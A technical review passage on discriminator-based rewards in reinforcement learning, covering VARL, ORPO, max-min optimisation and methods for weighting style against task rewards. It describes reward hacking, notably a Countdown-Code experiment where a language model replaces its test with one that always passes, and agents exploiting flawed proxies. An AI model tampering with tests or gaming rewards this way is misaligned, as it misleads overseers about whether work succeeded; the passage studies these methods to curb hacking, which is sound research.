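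The measure of variety is not fully independent of the training, because some of its 15 features overlap with what the discriminator read, which was summaries of each story's plot, characters and tone. However, the summaries and the evaluation came from different language models with different instructions.

### A test the model can rewrite

The third experiment used Countdown-Code, a task in which a model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For 2, 29 and 54 with a target of 56, one answer is 54/2 + 29. The model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, and is supposed to leave the test unchanged. Training runs whatever version of the test the model returns, so the model can earn the full task reward by replacing the test with one that always passes.

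The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them included this kind of tampering with the test. Damani and colleagues measured true accuracy with the original test and hacking as the gap between the two scores.

VARL raised the true accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters from 20% to 60%, nearly the accuracy reached by training on the original test. Its hacking rate was 1%. The comparison method was to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and then train it on the corruptible test, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. This method's hacking rate was above 96% at all three penalty coefficients tested (0, 0.001 and 0.01).

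They attribute this to what each method compares. The KL penalty adds up differences in the probability of each token, and a hacked answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator scores the answer as a whole and can learn to recognise a hack from one altered function. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test coefficients above 0.01, and a strong enough penalty would eventually keep the model from changing at all. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties on the occupancy measure also compare behaviour beyond single tokens.

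VARL's model started to hack around step 30 of training and then stopped. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking became common, the discriminator learned to classify hacked answers as the model's work, which lowered the reward for those answers. The formula for the best discriminator supports this. If hacks make up half of the model's accepted answers and 10% of the demonstrations, D is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for a hack and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for an honest answer.

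The same formula does not explain why the rate fell to 1%. At 1%, hacks make up about 2% of the answers that pass, so the best discriminator would give a hack a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.02) = 0.83 and an honest answer 0.48. Hacks would then earn more reward than honest answers, so the rate should have climbed back to at least 10%, the rate in the demonstrations. The replay buffer may be one reason it didn't. Half of the discriminator's examples of model behaviour were sampled at random from all past accepted answers, including hacks from early in training, which would keep D low for hacks. A model that rarely hacks also gets few chances to learn that hacking earns more reward. Either way, the 1% probably depends on how the discriminator was trained, and a designer can't count on a rate below that of the demonstrations.

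Damani and colleagues claim only that a learned reward can discourage reward hacking when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour, not that VARL will always prevent it.

### When the choice of formula mattered

Damani and colleagues repeated two of the experiments, adding D to the verifier's 0 or 1 with equal weights instead of multiplying them. This made little difference in bug fixing, but the product did much better on Countdown-Code.

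They attribute this to how easy the hacks are to find and to detect. Suppose a hacked answer always passes and has a D of 0.05, while an honest attempt has a D of 0.6 and succeeds 20% of the time:

| | Hacked answer | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.80 |
| Product | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

With the sum, a hack that the discriminator detects still earns more reward than honest work, unless honest work succeeds more than 45% of the time. A model that has turned to hacking gets no practice at honest work. Multiplying the rewards instead removes nearly all of the reward for a detected hack.

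The two rewards are compatible in bug fixing. Small edits look human whether or not they pass the tests, so a model that makes them can raise its task reward without making its edits look less human. The model also already passed the tests half the time before training. By contrast, the quickest way to earn Li, Woo and colleagues' brevity reward is to guess the answer without working it out, which makes it harder to solve the problem.

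The comparison includes only a sum with equal weights. In the example above, doubling the weight on D would give 1.1 for the hack and 1.4 for the honest attempt, so a sum with a better weight might also have prevented hacking. The product's advantage is that Damani and colleagues did not have to find that weight.

When the two rewards are multiplied, the verifier stops the model from earning reward by style alone, and the discriminator limits how much it can earn by tampering with the verifier. But a hack that both passes the verifier's test and looks like the demonstrations still earns full reward.

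### Raw stories and summaries

When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text of each story instead of a summary, it relied heavily on length. The model responded by changing the length of its stories, the discriminator adjusted, and the length swung back and forth during training. The judge also rated the stories lower than when the discriminator was given summaries.

Each summary had five parts of at most three sentences each, covering plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. The summaries hid the length and formatting of the original, so the discriminator had to use other differences. A poor choice of discriminator inputs does more harm when the rewards are multiplied than when they are added. If the discriminator can always identify the model's outputs from an irrelevant feature, a correct output gets almost no reward under multiplication, but under addition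 it would still be rewarded for being correct.

The inputs can be simple to design. In the other two tasks, Damani and colleagues removed the model's reasoning and left the code. For stories, they only had to write a prompt for the summaries, though that prompt now determines which human qualities the model learns.

To keep training stable, they also trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, so that the model did not start by learning from random scores. After that, they updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80%, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the model. They report that such measures reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

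VARL also needs both a task reward and a moderate number of demonstrations, and Damani and colleagues leave scarce demonstrations and noisy verifiers to future work. Noise could be a particular problem when the rewards are multiplied. If a verifier wrongly rejects a correct output, that output loses the style reward along with the success reward and drops out of the discriminator's training data.

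## Using a discriminator to limit reward hacking

The task reward can itself be wrong. In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed because the two usually go together. An agent that maximised this reward learned to stop a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, which sped up traffic on the highway but meant the drivers behind the stopped car never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a discriminator that compares the agent's driving with theirs can detect it and lower the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a training method with a mathematical guarantee.

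### Correlated proxies

The agent receives a task reward, not the true reward that the designer cares about. Laidlaw and colleagues call the task reward a correlated proxy if the two rewards have a positive correlation, κ, across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount in states and actions that the base policy never visits.

The definition also covers rewards learned from human ratings. If a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, then κ is at least 0.8.

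They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. This is a narrow definition, since an agent that exploits a loophole but still does slightly better than the base policy does not count as hacking. They studied five environments:

| Environment | Task reward | True reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Short commutes | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
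| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Includes the political cost | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies |
| Glucose | Low spending on insulin | Low health risk for a diabetic patient | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
| Language model | Score from a small reward model | Score from a reward model over 100 times larger | A model fine-tuned on example responses |
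| Tomato garden | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions |

In all five, the task reward and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but training on the task reward alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Let P be the agent's gain in average task reward over the base policy, and T its gain in average true reward. Both are in standard deviations, measured under the base policy. As before, p and q are the rates at which the base policy and the agent visit a state-action pair. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of q/p − 1 over the agent's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

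T ≥ [P − √(1 − κ²) × √χ²] / κ,

provided the agent only visits pairs that the base policy also visits. The proof is short:

1. Standardise both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy. Let e be the standardised task reward minus κ times the standardised true reward. Under the base policy, e has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − κ².
2. The agent's average of e is P − κT. Because the base policy's average is 0, this equals Σ (q − p)e.
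3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √(Σ p e²) × √(Σ (q − p)²/p), which is √(1 − κ²) × √χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose κ is 0.8 and χ² is 1. An agent that raises the task reward by 0.9 standard deviations has raised the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If it raises the task reward by only 0.5, the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

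The gain P cannot exceed √χ², because an agent has to change its behaviour to change its reward. With a correlation κ of 0.8, the bound is positive only if the agent achieves more than 60% of the largest gain possible for its divergence. With κ = 0.3, it has to achieve more than 95%, so a weakly correlated proxy gives the designer very little assurance.

The base policy has P = 0 and χ² = 0, so its bound is 0. A policy that maximises the bound therefore cannot have a lower true reward than the base policy, but it might not have a higher one. For every κ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above 0.

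### From the bound to a reward

Maximising the bound amounts to maximising

average task reward − c × √χ²,

and the theorem also suggests a value for c, which is smaller when the correlation is stronger. For the best discriminator, the ratio q/p equals (1 − D)/D. Taking the slope of the penalty with respect to q gives the reward for each step:

task reward − (c/√χ²) × [(1 − D)/D − 1].

This discriminator reward falls much faster than the log-odds reward as behaviour becomes less like the base policy's:

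| D | Log-odds reward | Chi-squared reward, before scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | −8 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −98 |

Laidlaw and colleagues call the algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It follows GAIL's training loop, but in each round it also collects new behaviour from the base policy, estimates χ² from the discriminator's output, and updates the agent with the adjusted reward. Because the base policy can keep generating examples, the discriminator need not rely on a fixed set of recordings. In the glucose environment, the discriminator's output closely matched the exact log-ratio of the two policies' rates.

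Large ratios still caused numerical errors, and training failed without a limit on the discriminator term, so the algorithm clips the term. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller barely changed the results. But clipping bounds the penalty, so the theorem applies to the ideal objective and not strictly to the algorithm.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Designers often use a simpler penalty that compares the agent's action probabilities with the base policy's in each state. It needs no discriminator and is the usual choice for language models. It can fail in the glucose environment, where the task reward favours saving money on insulin, so an agent learns to give slightly less than the base policy does. Each dose looks normal, but the effects accumulate, and the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure compares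 the glucose levels as well as the doses.

In a simpler example, a patient starts out healthy, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of taking an action that makes the patient permanently ill, while the agent has a 2% chance. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time spent ill is 50% under the base policy and 66% under the agent. The average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.0013, but the divergence between their state distributions is 0.057, over 40 times larger.

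With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and γ = 0.999, the time spent ill rises by about the same amount, but the penalty on actions is ten times smaller again. So whatever weight the designer chooses, a long enough task makes the penalty too weak. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee that true reward improves.

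Language models that write a single response to a prompt are an exception. The model does not influence the prompt, so comparing responses is the same as comparing occupancy measures. This is not true when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with several penalties and measured the true reward (higher is better). The traffic and glucose scores are in thousands:

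| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 | 6.2 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – | 6.9 |
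| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | – | 8.5 |

The chi-squared penalty on occupancy beat both penalties on actions in all four environments where the two approaches differ. The contrast is clearest in the glucose environment, where the occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. The penalties on actions left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did.

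Some of these conditions favour the method. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best weight tested, and choosing that weight required the true reward, which a designer would not have. In traffic, an agent with a quarter of the best weight scored about −54, nearly as bad as an agent with no penalty. The base policies were also sensible. In the tomato garden, the base policy was a good policy with random mistakes added, so an agent could improve a great deal by making fewer mistakes.

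The language model results are evidence for the chi-squared divergence but not for discriminators, because the experiment computed the penalty directly from the model's probabilities. A separate language model compared the penalised models' responses with the base policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with KL. The penalties differed more in reliability, because one of the five KL runs won only 12% of comparisons while every chi-squared run won at least 52%.

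### When no weight works

A penalty strong enough to prevent a hack might also prevent the improvement the designer wants. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested whether any penalty weight could avoid this by comparing three policies: the base policy, an intended policy that does the task as the designer wants, and one that hacks the reward. A useful weight has to give the intended policy the highest total reward.

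Each policy's total is its task return minus c times its divergence from the base policy. The base policy's divergence is zero, so the intended policy beats it when

c < (intended return − base return) / intended divergence.

The intended policy beats the hack when c × (hack divergence − intended divergence) is greater than hack return − intended return. If the hack is further from the base policy, this means

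c > (hack return − intended return) / (hack divergence − intended divergence).

If the hack is equally close or closer and has the higher task return, no positive weight can rank the intended policy above it.

Suppose the base policy has a task return of 10, the intended policy 16 and the hack 30, and the hack's divergence is 5. If the intended policy's divergence is 1, c must be above 14/4 = 3.5 and below 6/1 = 6, so c = 5 works. If its divergence is 2, c must be above 14/3 = 4.7 and below 6/2 = 3, which is impossible:

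| Intended divergence | c | Base policy | Intended policy | Hack | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 5 | Intended policy |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 11 | 17.5 | Hack |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Base policy |

When the hack has the higher task return, the two conditions reduce to one. A suitable weight exists only if the intended policy gains more task return per unit of divergence than the hack does. Here the hack gains 20/5 = 4 per unit. The intended policy gains 6 per unit if its divergence is 1, but only 3 per unit if its divergence is 2.

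Opryshko and colleagues applied the test to four gridworlds. For each, they trained the base policy in a safe version without the loophole, the hack on the flawed reward, and the intended policy on the true reward. They made the policies partly random in two ways, either by favouring actions with higher estimated values (softmax) or by taking a random action 5% of the time. The table gives the share of ten training runs for which a suitable weight existed:

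| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In 9 of the 16 cases, no run had a suitable weight. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, worth 1 per step, and avoid rocks, worth −1. Flipping a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. The hack then earns so much more than the intended policy that any penalty large enough to prevent it also makes the base policy score higher than the intended one.

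This objection is serious, but it applies a higher standard than Laidlaw and colleagues do. Their theorem guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the base policy, and a penalised agent might learn a fourth policy that is better than the base policy but not the best. The test included no agents trained with the penalty, so it cannot rule this out.

The base policy also makes a large difference. ORPO raised the true reward in its tomato garden from 5.9 to 9.2, whereas most runs of the similar Tomato Watering test had no suitable weight. One likely reason is that ORPO's base policy had learned from the true reward in the same environment, so it was close to the intended policy. For Tomato Watering, Opryshko and colleagues used a base policy from the safe version, and they say it transferred imperfectly.

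Whether a workable weight exists also depends on the choice of divergence. Squaring the divergences in the impossible example gives 4 for the intended policy and 25 for the hack, and any weight between 0.67 and 1.5 then works. If those divergences are values of √χ², squaring them gives χ². But the bound on the true reward contains the square root, so removing it gives a different objective from the one the guarantee covers.

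Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that uses neither a base policy nor a discriminator. When the agent has a new experience with an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. The method performed as well as training on the true reward in the four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. However, it needs some initial data without hacking, and training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It also cannot reject a hack that the agent's current estimates already favour.

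### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO trains on one task reward and adds a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead assumes that the true reward could be any reward that has correlation κ with the task reward under the base policy. It trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards, which is called max-min optimisation.

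They found a formula for the worst case. Using the same units as before, the agent's gain in true reward is at least

κP − √(1 − κ²) × √(χ² − P²).

Any reward in the set is κ times the standardised task reward plus √(1 − κ²) times a quantity uncorrelated with the task reward. An adversary can choose this quantity to punish whatever the agent does more often than the base policy, but it cannot punish the part of the agent's change from the base policy that follows the task reward. Intuitively, this is why the formula subtracts P² from χ².

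For κ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and P = 0.9, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. Both bounds are zero when P = √(1 − κ²) × √χ², so they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. The new formula gives a tighter bound on the size of the improvement and can rank policies differently.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's original implementation trains the discriminator for only a few steps per round, so the discriminator underestimates how unusual some of the agent's behaviour is. The agent therefore still visits states and actions that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. In the traffic environment, training the discriminator for longer roughly halved the share of time the agent spent on them, and max-min training reduced it to zero.

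Worst-case returns rose in four environments, from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic, from −27.5 to −1.7 for glucose, and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the language model. However, the base policy's worst-case return is 0 by definition, so each of these agents did worse on the max-min objective than if it had not been trained. The method limits the possible damage much better than ORPO does, but it does not guarantee an improvement, and its training does not reach the best policy for its own objective.

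The actual true rewards were much closer together (traffic and glucose are again in thousands):

| Environment | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO, discriminator trained longer | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | – | 16.3 |
| Tomato garden | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 8.2 |

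(The traffic scores differ from those of Laidlaw and colleagues even for the base policy, so only comparisons within this table are meaningful.)

Max-min training beat ORPO in two environments and did worse in three. In both environments where it won, training ORPO's discriminator for longer gave almost the same score, so most of the gain probably came from the better discriminator. The comparison favours ORPO in one respect, because Liu and colleagues chose ORPO's weight using the true reward but chose κ for max-min training using the worst-case return.

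Max-min training was also sensitive to κ. In the traffic environment, it did better than the base policy at κ = 0.3 and 0.4 but worse at the other seven values tested between 0.1 and 0.9. The worst-case return was highest at 0.3, so choosing κ by that measure would have given a good value.

A designer who knows more about the true reward can narrow the set of possible rewards. Liu and colleagues tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The agent's worst-case gain was then positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they used the true reward's features, some of which the agent had not trained with, the worst case was a loss of 0.12 in traffic and 0.17 in the pandemic. The calculated weights also show which features the agent is most vulnerable on, which can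 help the designer find flaws.

### Useful novelty and familiar hacks

A discriminator estimates how often the base policy does something, not whether it is a good idea. Its penalty is therefore the same for a better strategy that the base policy rarely uses as for an equally rare hack. This may explain the pandemic results of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their best penalised agent, which used a KL penalty on states alone, closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. If good pandemic policy is very different from what governments did, penalising that difference will discourage it.

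Conversely, the penalty can be too small when the base policy already hacks. Suppose an agent in the tomato garden spends all its time in the sprinkler. If the base policy is there 0.01% of the time, χ² is 1/0.0001 − 1 = 9,999 and the penalty is about 100c. If the base policy is there 5% of the time, χ² is 19 and the penalty is about 4.4c. The same limit applies to demonstrations that include hacks, such as those in the Countdown-Code experiment, 10% of which tampered with the test.

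Rare behaviour is also hard to measure. In the pandemic and glucose environments, Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator never identified anything as completely new, even after longer training. They suggest that it may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events. A low penalty can therefore mean that the agent is behaving normally or that the discriminator has missed unusual behaviour.

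Before training, a designer can check whether the base policy already exploits loopholes in the task reward. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the policy's behaviour and calculating its correlation with the task reward. If the policy often exploits a loophole, those cases will have a high task reward but a low true reward, which lowers the correlation. The check misses loopholes that the base policy has never exploited, so for those the designer still depends on the discriminator to detect that the agent's behaviour is new.

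## Choosing the weight between the two rewards

In some tasks no mixing weight λ makes the intended behaviour optimal, as the gridworld tests of reward hacking showed. Even where a good weight exists, it is hard to guess, because λ sets each reward's share at a single step, but the agent maximises totals over whole episodes, and the two rewards can add up very differently.

### Why equal weights can be very unequal

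Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps, the discriminator reward averages 0.5 per step, and the task reward is 1 on the last step if the agent has succeeded. With γ = 0.99, their values at the start of the episode are

discriminator reward: 0.5 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 47.5

task reward: 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.05.

At λ = 0.5, the total imitation reward is about 960 times the total success reward. The two totals would be equal if c were about 0.001.

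Total rewards are only a rough guide, because the agent responds to differences between policies. If every policy earned exactly 0.5 per step from the discriminator, the discriminator reward would have no effect. The same weight also penalizes a long departure from the demonstrations far more than a short one. If the agent has to move less naturally for the whole episode to succeed, success is worthwhile only when this lowers the discriminator reward by less than 0.0005 per step. If it has to move unnaturally only for the last ten steps, it can give up almost 0.1 per step.

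The designer can correct the imbalance by changing c or by changing when the task reward arrives. In the block-stacking task of Zhu and colleagues, the arm receives 1 on every step that the blocks stay stacked, so the task reward accumulates just as the discriminator reward does. Agents that learned to stack had average returns above 400 over 500 steps. A discriminator reward of −log(1 − D) totals 347 over the same period if D stays at 1/2, so equal weights give the two rewards roughly equal shares of the return.

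A weight that is right at the start of training may be wrong later, because the discriminator changes. Suppose an undertrained discriminator gives a natural movement a D of 0.5 and an awkward one 0.4. With the log-odds reward, the awkward movement earns 0.41 less than the natural one. If further training lowers the awkward movement's D to 0.1 while the natural movement's stays at 0.5, the difference grows to 2.2. This has the same effect on the difference as multiplying c by more than five.

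With the least-squares reward, the effective weight of the discriminator reward can also fall. If the discriminator is so confident that it gives two movements a D near zero, both earn almost nothing, and the discriminator reward gives the agent little reason to prefer either. Dividing this reward by its recent standard deviation keeps its size steady, but also magnifies the remaining noise when all movements score nearly the same.

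### Fixed weights and sweeps

The simplest method is to train agents with several fixed weights and keep the best one. When Zhu and colleagues did this for stacking, every λ from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well. This is a wide range, since c varies more than fivefold across it, from 0.43 to 2.3. However, the result comes from one task whose two rewards were already of similar size. If the arm had received only a single reward of 1 at the end, the same values of λ would have made imitation count hundreds of times more than the task.

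Published weights for robots and animated characters lie in a similar range:

| System | λ | c | Size of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, robot arm | 0.5 | 1 | Discriminator reward up to 10 per step; task reward up to 1 for stacking |
| Peng and colleagues, animated characters | 0.5 | 1 | Both between 0 and 1 when following a heading |
| Escontrela and colleagues, robot dog | 0.65 | 1.9 | Task reward has one term for linear speed and one for turning |
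| Lessa and colleagues, simulated four-legged robot | 0.6 | 1.5 | Style reward between 0 and 1; task reward includes penalties |
| Ma and colleagues, hammering arm | 0.4 | 0.67 | One task term is multiplied by 100,000 |
| Mo and colleagues, simulated humanoids | 0.5 | 1 | Task reward has 2–4 terms |

The weights in this table agree less than they appear to. Ma and colleagues' λ of 0.4 looks only slightly weaker than the others, but because of the factor of 100,000, their style reward can do little more than decide between equally forceful blows. A designer who copies a weight from this table also has to copy the scale of both rewards, the episode length and the discount factor.

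Sweeps work best when the designer varies c by constant factors. A sweep over λ = 0.1, 0.2, through 0.9 would miss the right weight for the 300-step example above, because even the smallest of these values corresponds to c = 0.11, which is about 100 times too large.

The designer cannot use the total reward to compare policies trained with different values of λ, because its definition changes with λ. Instead, the designer has to measure task return and style separately and decide how much of one to give up for the other. Sweeps also take a lot of compute. Peng and colleagues needed roughly 30–140 hours on 16 processor cores to train each policy. Testing seven weights with five training runs each would take at least 1,000 hours on that hardware, and the designer might have to repeat the sweep for the next task.

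### Fading out the discriminator reward

A designer can start with strong imitation and reduce it during training instead of keeping c fixed. This suits tasks with sparse rewards, where demonstrations help most before the agent can do the task and may hold the agent back later.

Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to c, which makes the timing awkward. In the earlier example with behaviours A and B, only B earns a task reward. If c falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 policy updates, the best share of B is 23% at the start, 45% at update 500 and 94% at update 800. Almost two-thirds of the total change falls between updates 500 and 800, and the discriminator has to adapt to it as it happens.

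A schedule can also bring c to zero before the agent has found the task reward, leaving nothing to guide it. Żołna and colleagues avoided this by tying the schedule to the agent's recent success rate instead of time, so the imitation reward returned if performance fell. Their method needs a clear definition of success, which a task such as following speed commands does not have.

There is little evidence that fading out the discriminator reward helps. In Jing and colleagues' test on a simulated four-legged robot, shrinking a distance penalty during training helped, but the agent still scored far below the imperfect demonstrator. Fading to zero is also wrong for an agent that should keep its style. It is dangerous when the discriminator is meant to prevent reward hacking, because it removes the protection just as the agent becomes more capable.

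Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* that tuning weights or designing schedules by hand is tedious and doesn't guarantee a near-optimal task reward. Two other approaches use a calculation or a constraint instead.

### A weight from the correlation between rewards

When the task reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues suggests a value for the weight:

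c = σ × √(1 − κ²).

σ is the standard deviation of the task reward under the base policy, and κ is its correlation with the true reward. The weight multiplies the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so it cannot be reused with a different discriminator reward. The rule gives c = 0.87σ at κ = 0.5 and c = 0.44σ at κ = 0.9, so a much better proxy only halves the weight.

The designer can measure σ by running the base policy, but κ depends on the true reward, which the designer can't calculate everywhere. The designer can estimate κ by having people rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour. With 100 independent ratings and a measured correlation of 0.9, a standard 95% interval for κ runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. This puts c between 0.36σ and 0.52σ, which is precise enough to be useful. Getting the ratings is harder, because the theorem concerns the reward of single steps, and a person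 may be unable to say how good one moment of traffic or one dose of insulin was.

We can choose c without knowing κ. An agent that maximises the penalised objective must gain at least c√χ² in task reward over the base policy, because otherwise copying the base policy would score higher. The bound on the true reward is then non-negative for any c at or above the rule's value. Since √(1 − κ²) is less than 1, c = σ is large enough for every positive correlation.

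Laidlaw and colleagues did not use the rule to pick a weight. They tried seven multiples of σ, and their results make it possible to check how the rule would have done. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| c | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | −59.1 | −27.2 | −164 | 0.5 |
| 0.02σ | −58.2 | −11.2 | −127 | 0.6 |
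| 0.05σ | −54.4 | −11.7 | −93.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.1σ | −1.35 | −12.0 | −55.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.2σ | −1.15 | −12.2 | −47.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.5σ | −1.38 | −12.3 | −50.9 | 8.6 |
| σ | −1.85 | −12.2 | −113 | 8.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |

A designer who assumed κ = 0.9 would have chosen a weight close to the one in the 0.5σ row, which was nearly the best in three environments but gave no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic environment. Smaller weights did better, which is expected because the rule guards against the worst true reward consistent with κ. The rule would give 0.2σ if κ were 0.98.

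In traffic and the tomato garden, too small a weight did far more damage than too large a weight, and results changed abruptly between the two. In traffic, doubling c from 0.05σ to 0.1σ raised the median from −54.4 to −1.35. The five runs at 0.1σ still had a standard deviation of 30, so at least one must have gone badly wrong. One good run near such a threshold is therefore not enough to show that a weight is reliable.

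Glucose is the exception to the advice to err towards a high weight. At c = σ, the agent did much worse than the base policy, even though it started training as a copy of it. The theory rules this out for an agent that maximises the objective, so training must have missed the maximum, perhaps because errors in the discriminator's output matter more when they are weighted more heavily.

The rule also changes the weight on the discriminator's term as the agent moves away from the base policy. In the reward for each step, this weight is c/√χ², which is 2c when the agent is close to the base policy (χ² = 0.25) and 0.5c once χ² has grown to 4. The trade-off between task reward and unusual behaviour therefore shifts by a factor of four, even though the designer fixes c.

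### Setting a minimum for the task instead of a weight

Many designers would find it easier to say how much task performance they are willing to lose than to choose c. Wen and colleagues build their method on that choice:

maximise the style return, provided that the task return is at least α × the best known task return.

With α = 0.9, the agent may give up a tenth of its task return for style. A multiplier, m, enforces the condition by changing the balance between the rewards during training. The task gets a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and style gets the rest, so c = e⁻ᵐ. At m = 0 the weights are equal, at m = 2 style has 12%, and at m = 4 it has 2%. Training works as follows:

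1. Train on the task reward alone until performance levels off, and record the average task return as the best known value.
2. Collect new behaviour with the current policy, and calculate the task and style rewards.
3. For each reward separately, estimate the advantage of every action over the policy's average action. Rescale both sets of advantages to a common size and combine them using the current weights.
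4. Update the policy and the discriminator.
5. If the task return is below the minimum, raise m. If it is above, lower m, which leaves more room for style.
6. From time to time, raise the best known value if the agent has beaten it, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first step gives a task return of 100, so the minimum is 90. If the return drops to 80 while the agent learns to imitate, m increases and the task reward gets more weight until the return is back above 90. If imitation helps and the return rises to 120, the minimum becomes 108. As published, m is always positive, so the style reward never gets more than half of the weight, even when the return is far above the minimum.

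Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks whose demonstrations only partly matched the task. A robot arm had to reach a target efficiently, but its demonstrations showed wavy movements. ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, had to walk forwards or sideways with demonstrations that mostly showed forward trotting. GR1, a humanoid, had to walk on flat ground, stairs and stepping stones with recordings from flat ground only. The arm's style reward compared its pose with a recorded clip, while the other robots used a discriminator with the least-squares reward. The comparison included agents with fixed style weights of 0.2 and 0.5.

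With a fixed weight of 0.5, agents imitated the demonstrations best but failed on the stairs and stepping stones. The constrained agents came close to the task reward of agents trained on the task alone, and imitated better than agents trained with any other method that could do the tasks. Imitation was measured by the distance between the robot's trajectory and the demonstrations, so the results did not rely on the discriminator's own scores.

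Only two fixed weights were tested, and a weight of 0.3 might have done as well as the method on some tasks. If m settles by the end of training, the result is much like training with a well-chosen fixed weight. The method's advantage is that it finds the weight in one run and can find different weights for stairs and flat ground.

On the real ANYmal-D, the constrained policy used 1,143 joules of mechanical work per episode, 14.5% less than the 1,337 joules used by a policy trained on the task reward alone. The standard deviations were 450 and 515 joules, so the saving is uncertain. The robot's feet also stayed in the air longer at each step, 0.37 seconds instead of 0.28, which is clearer evidence that its gait had changed.

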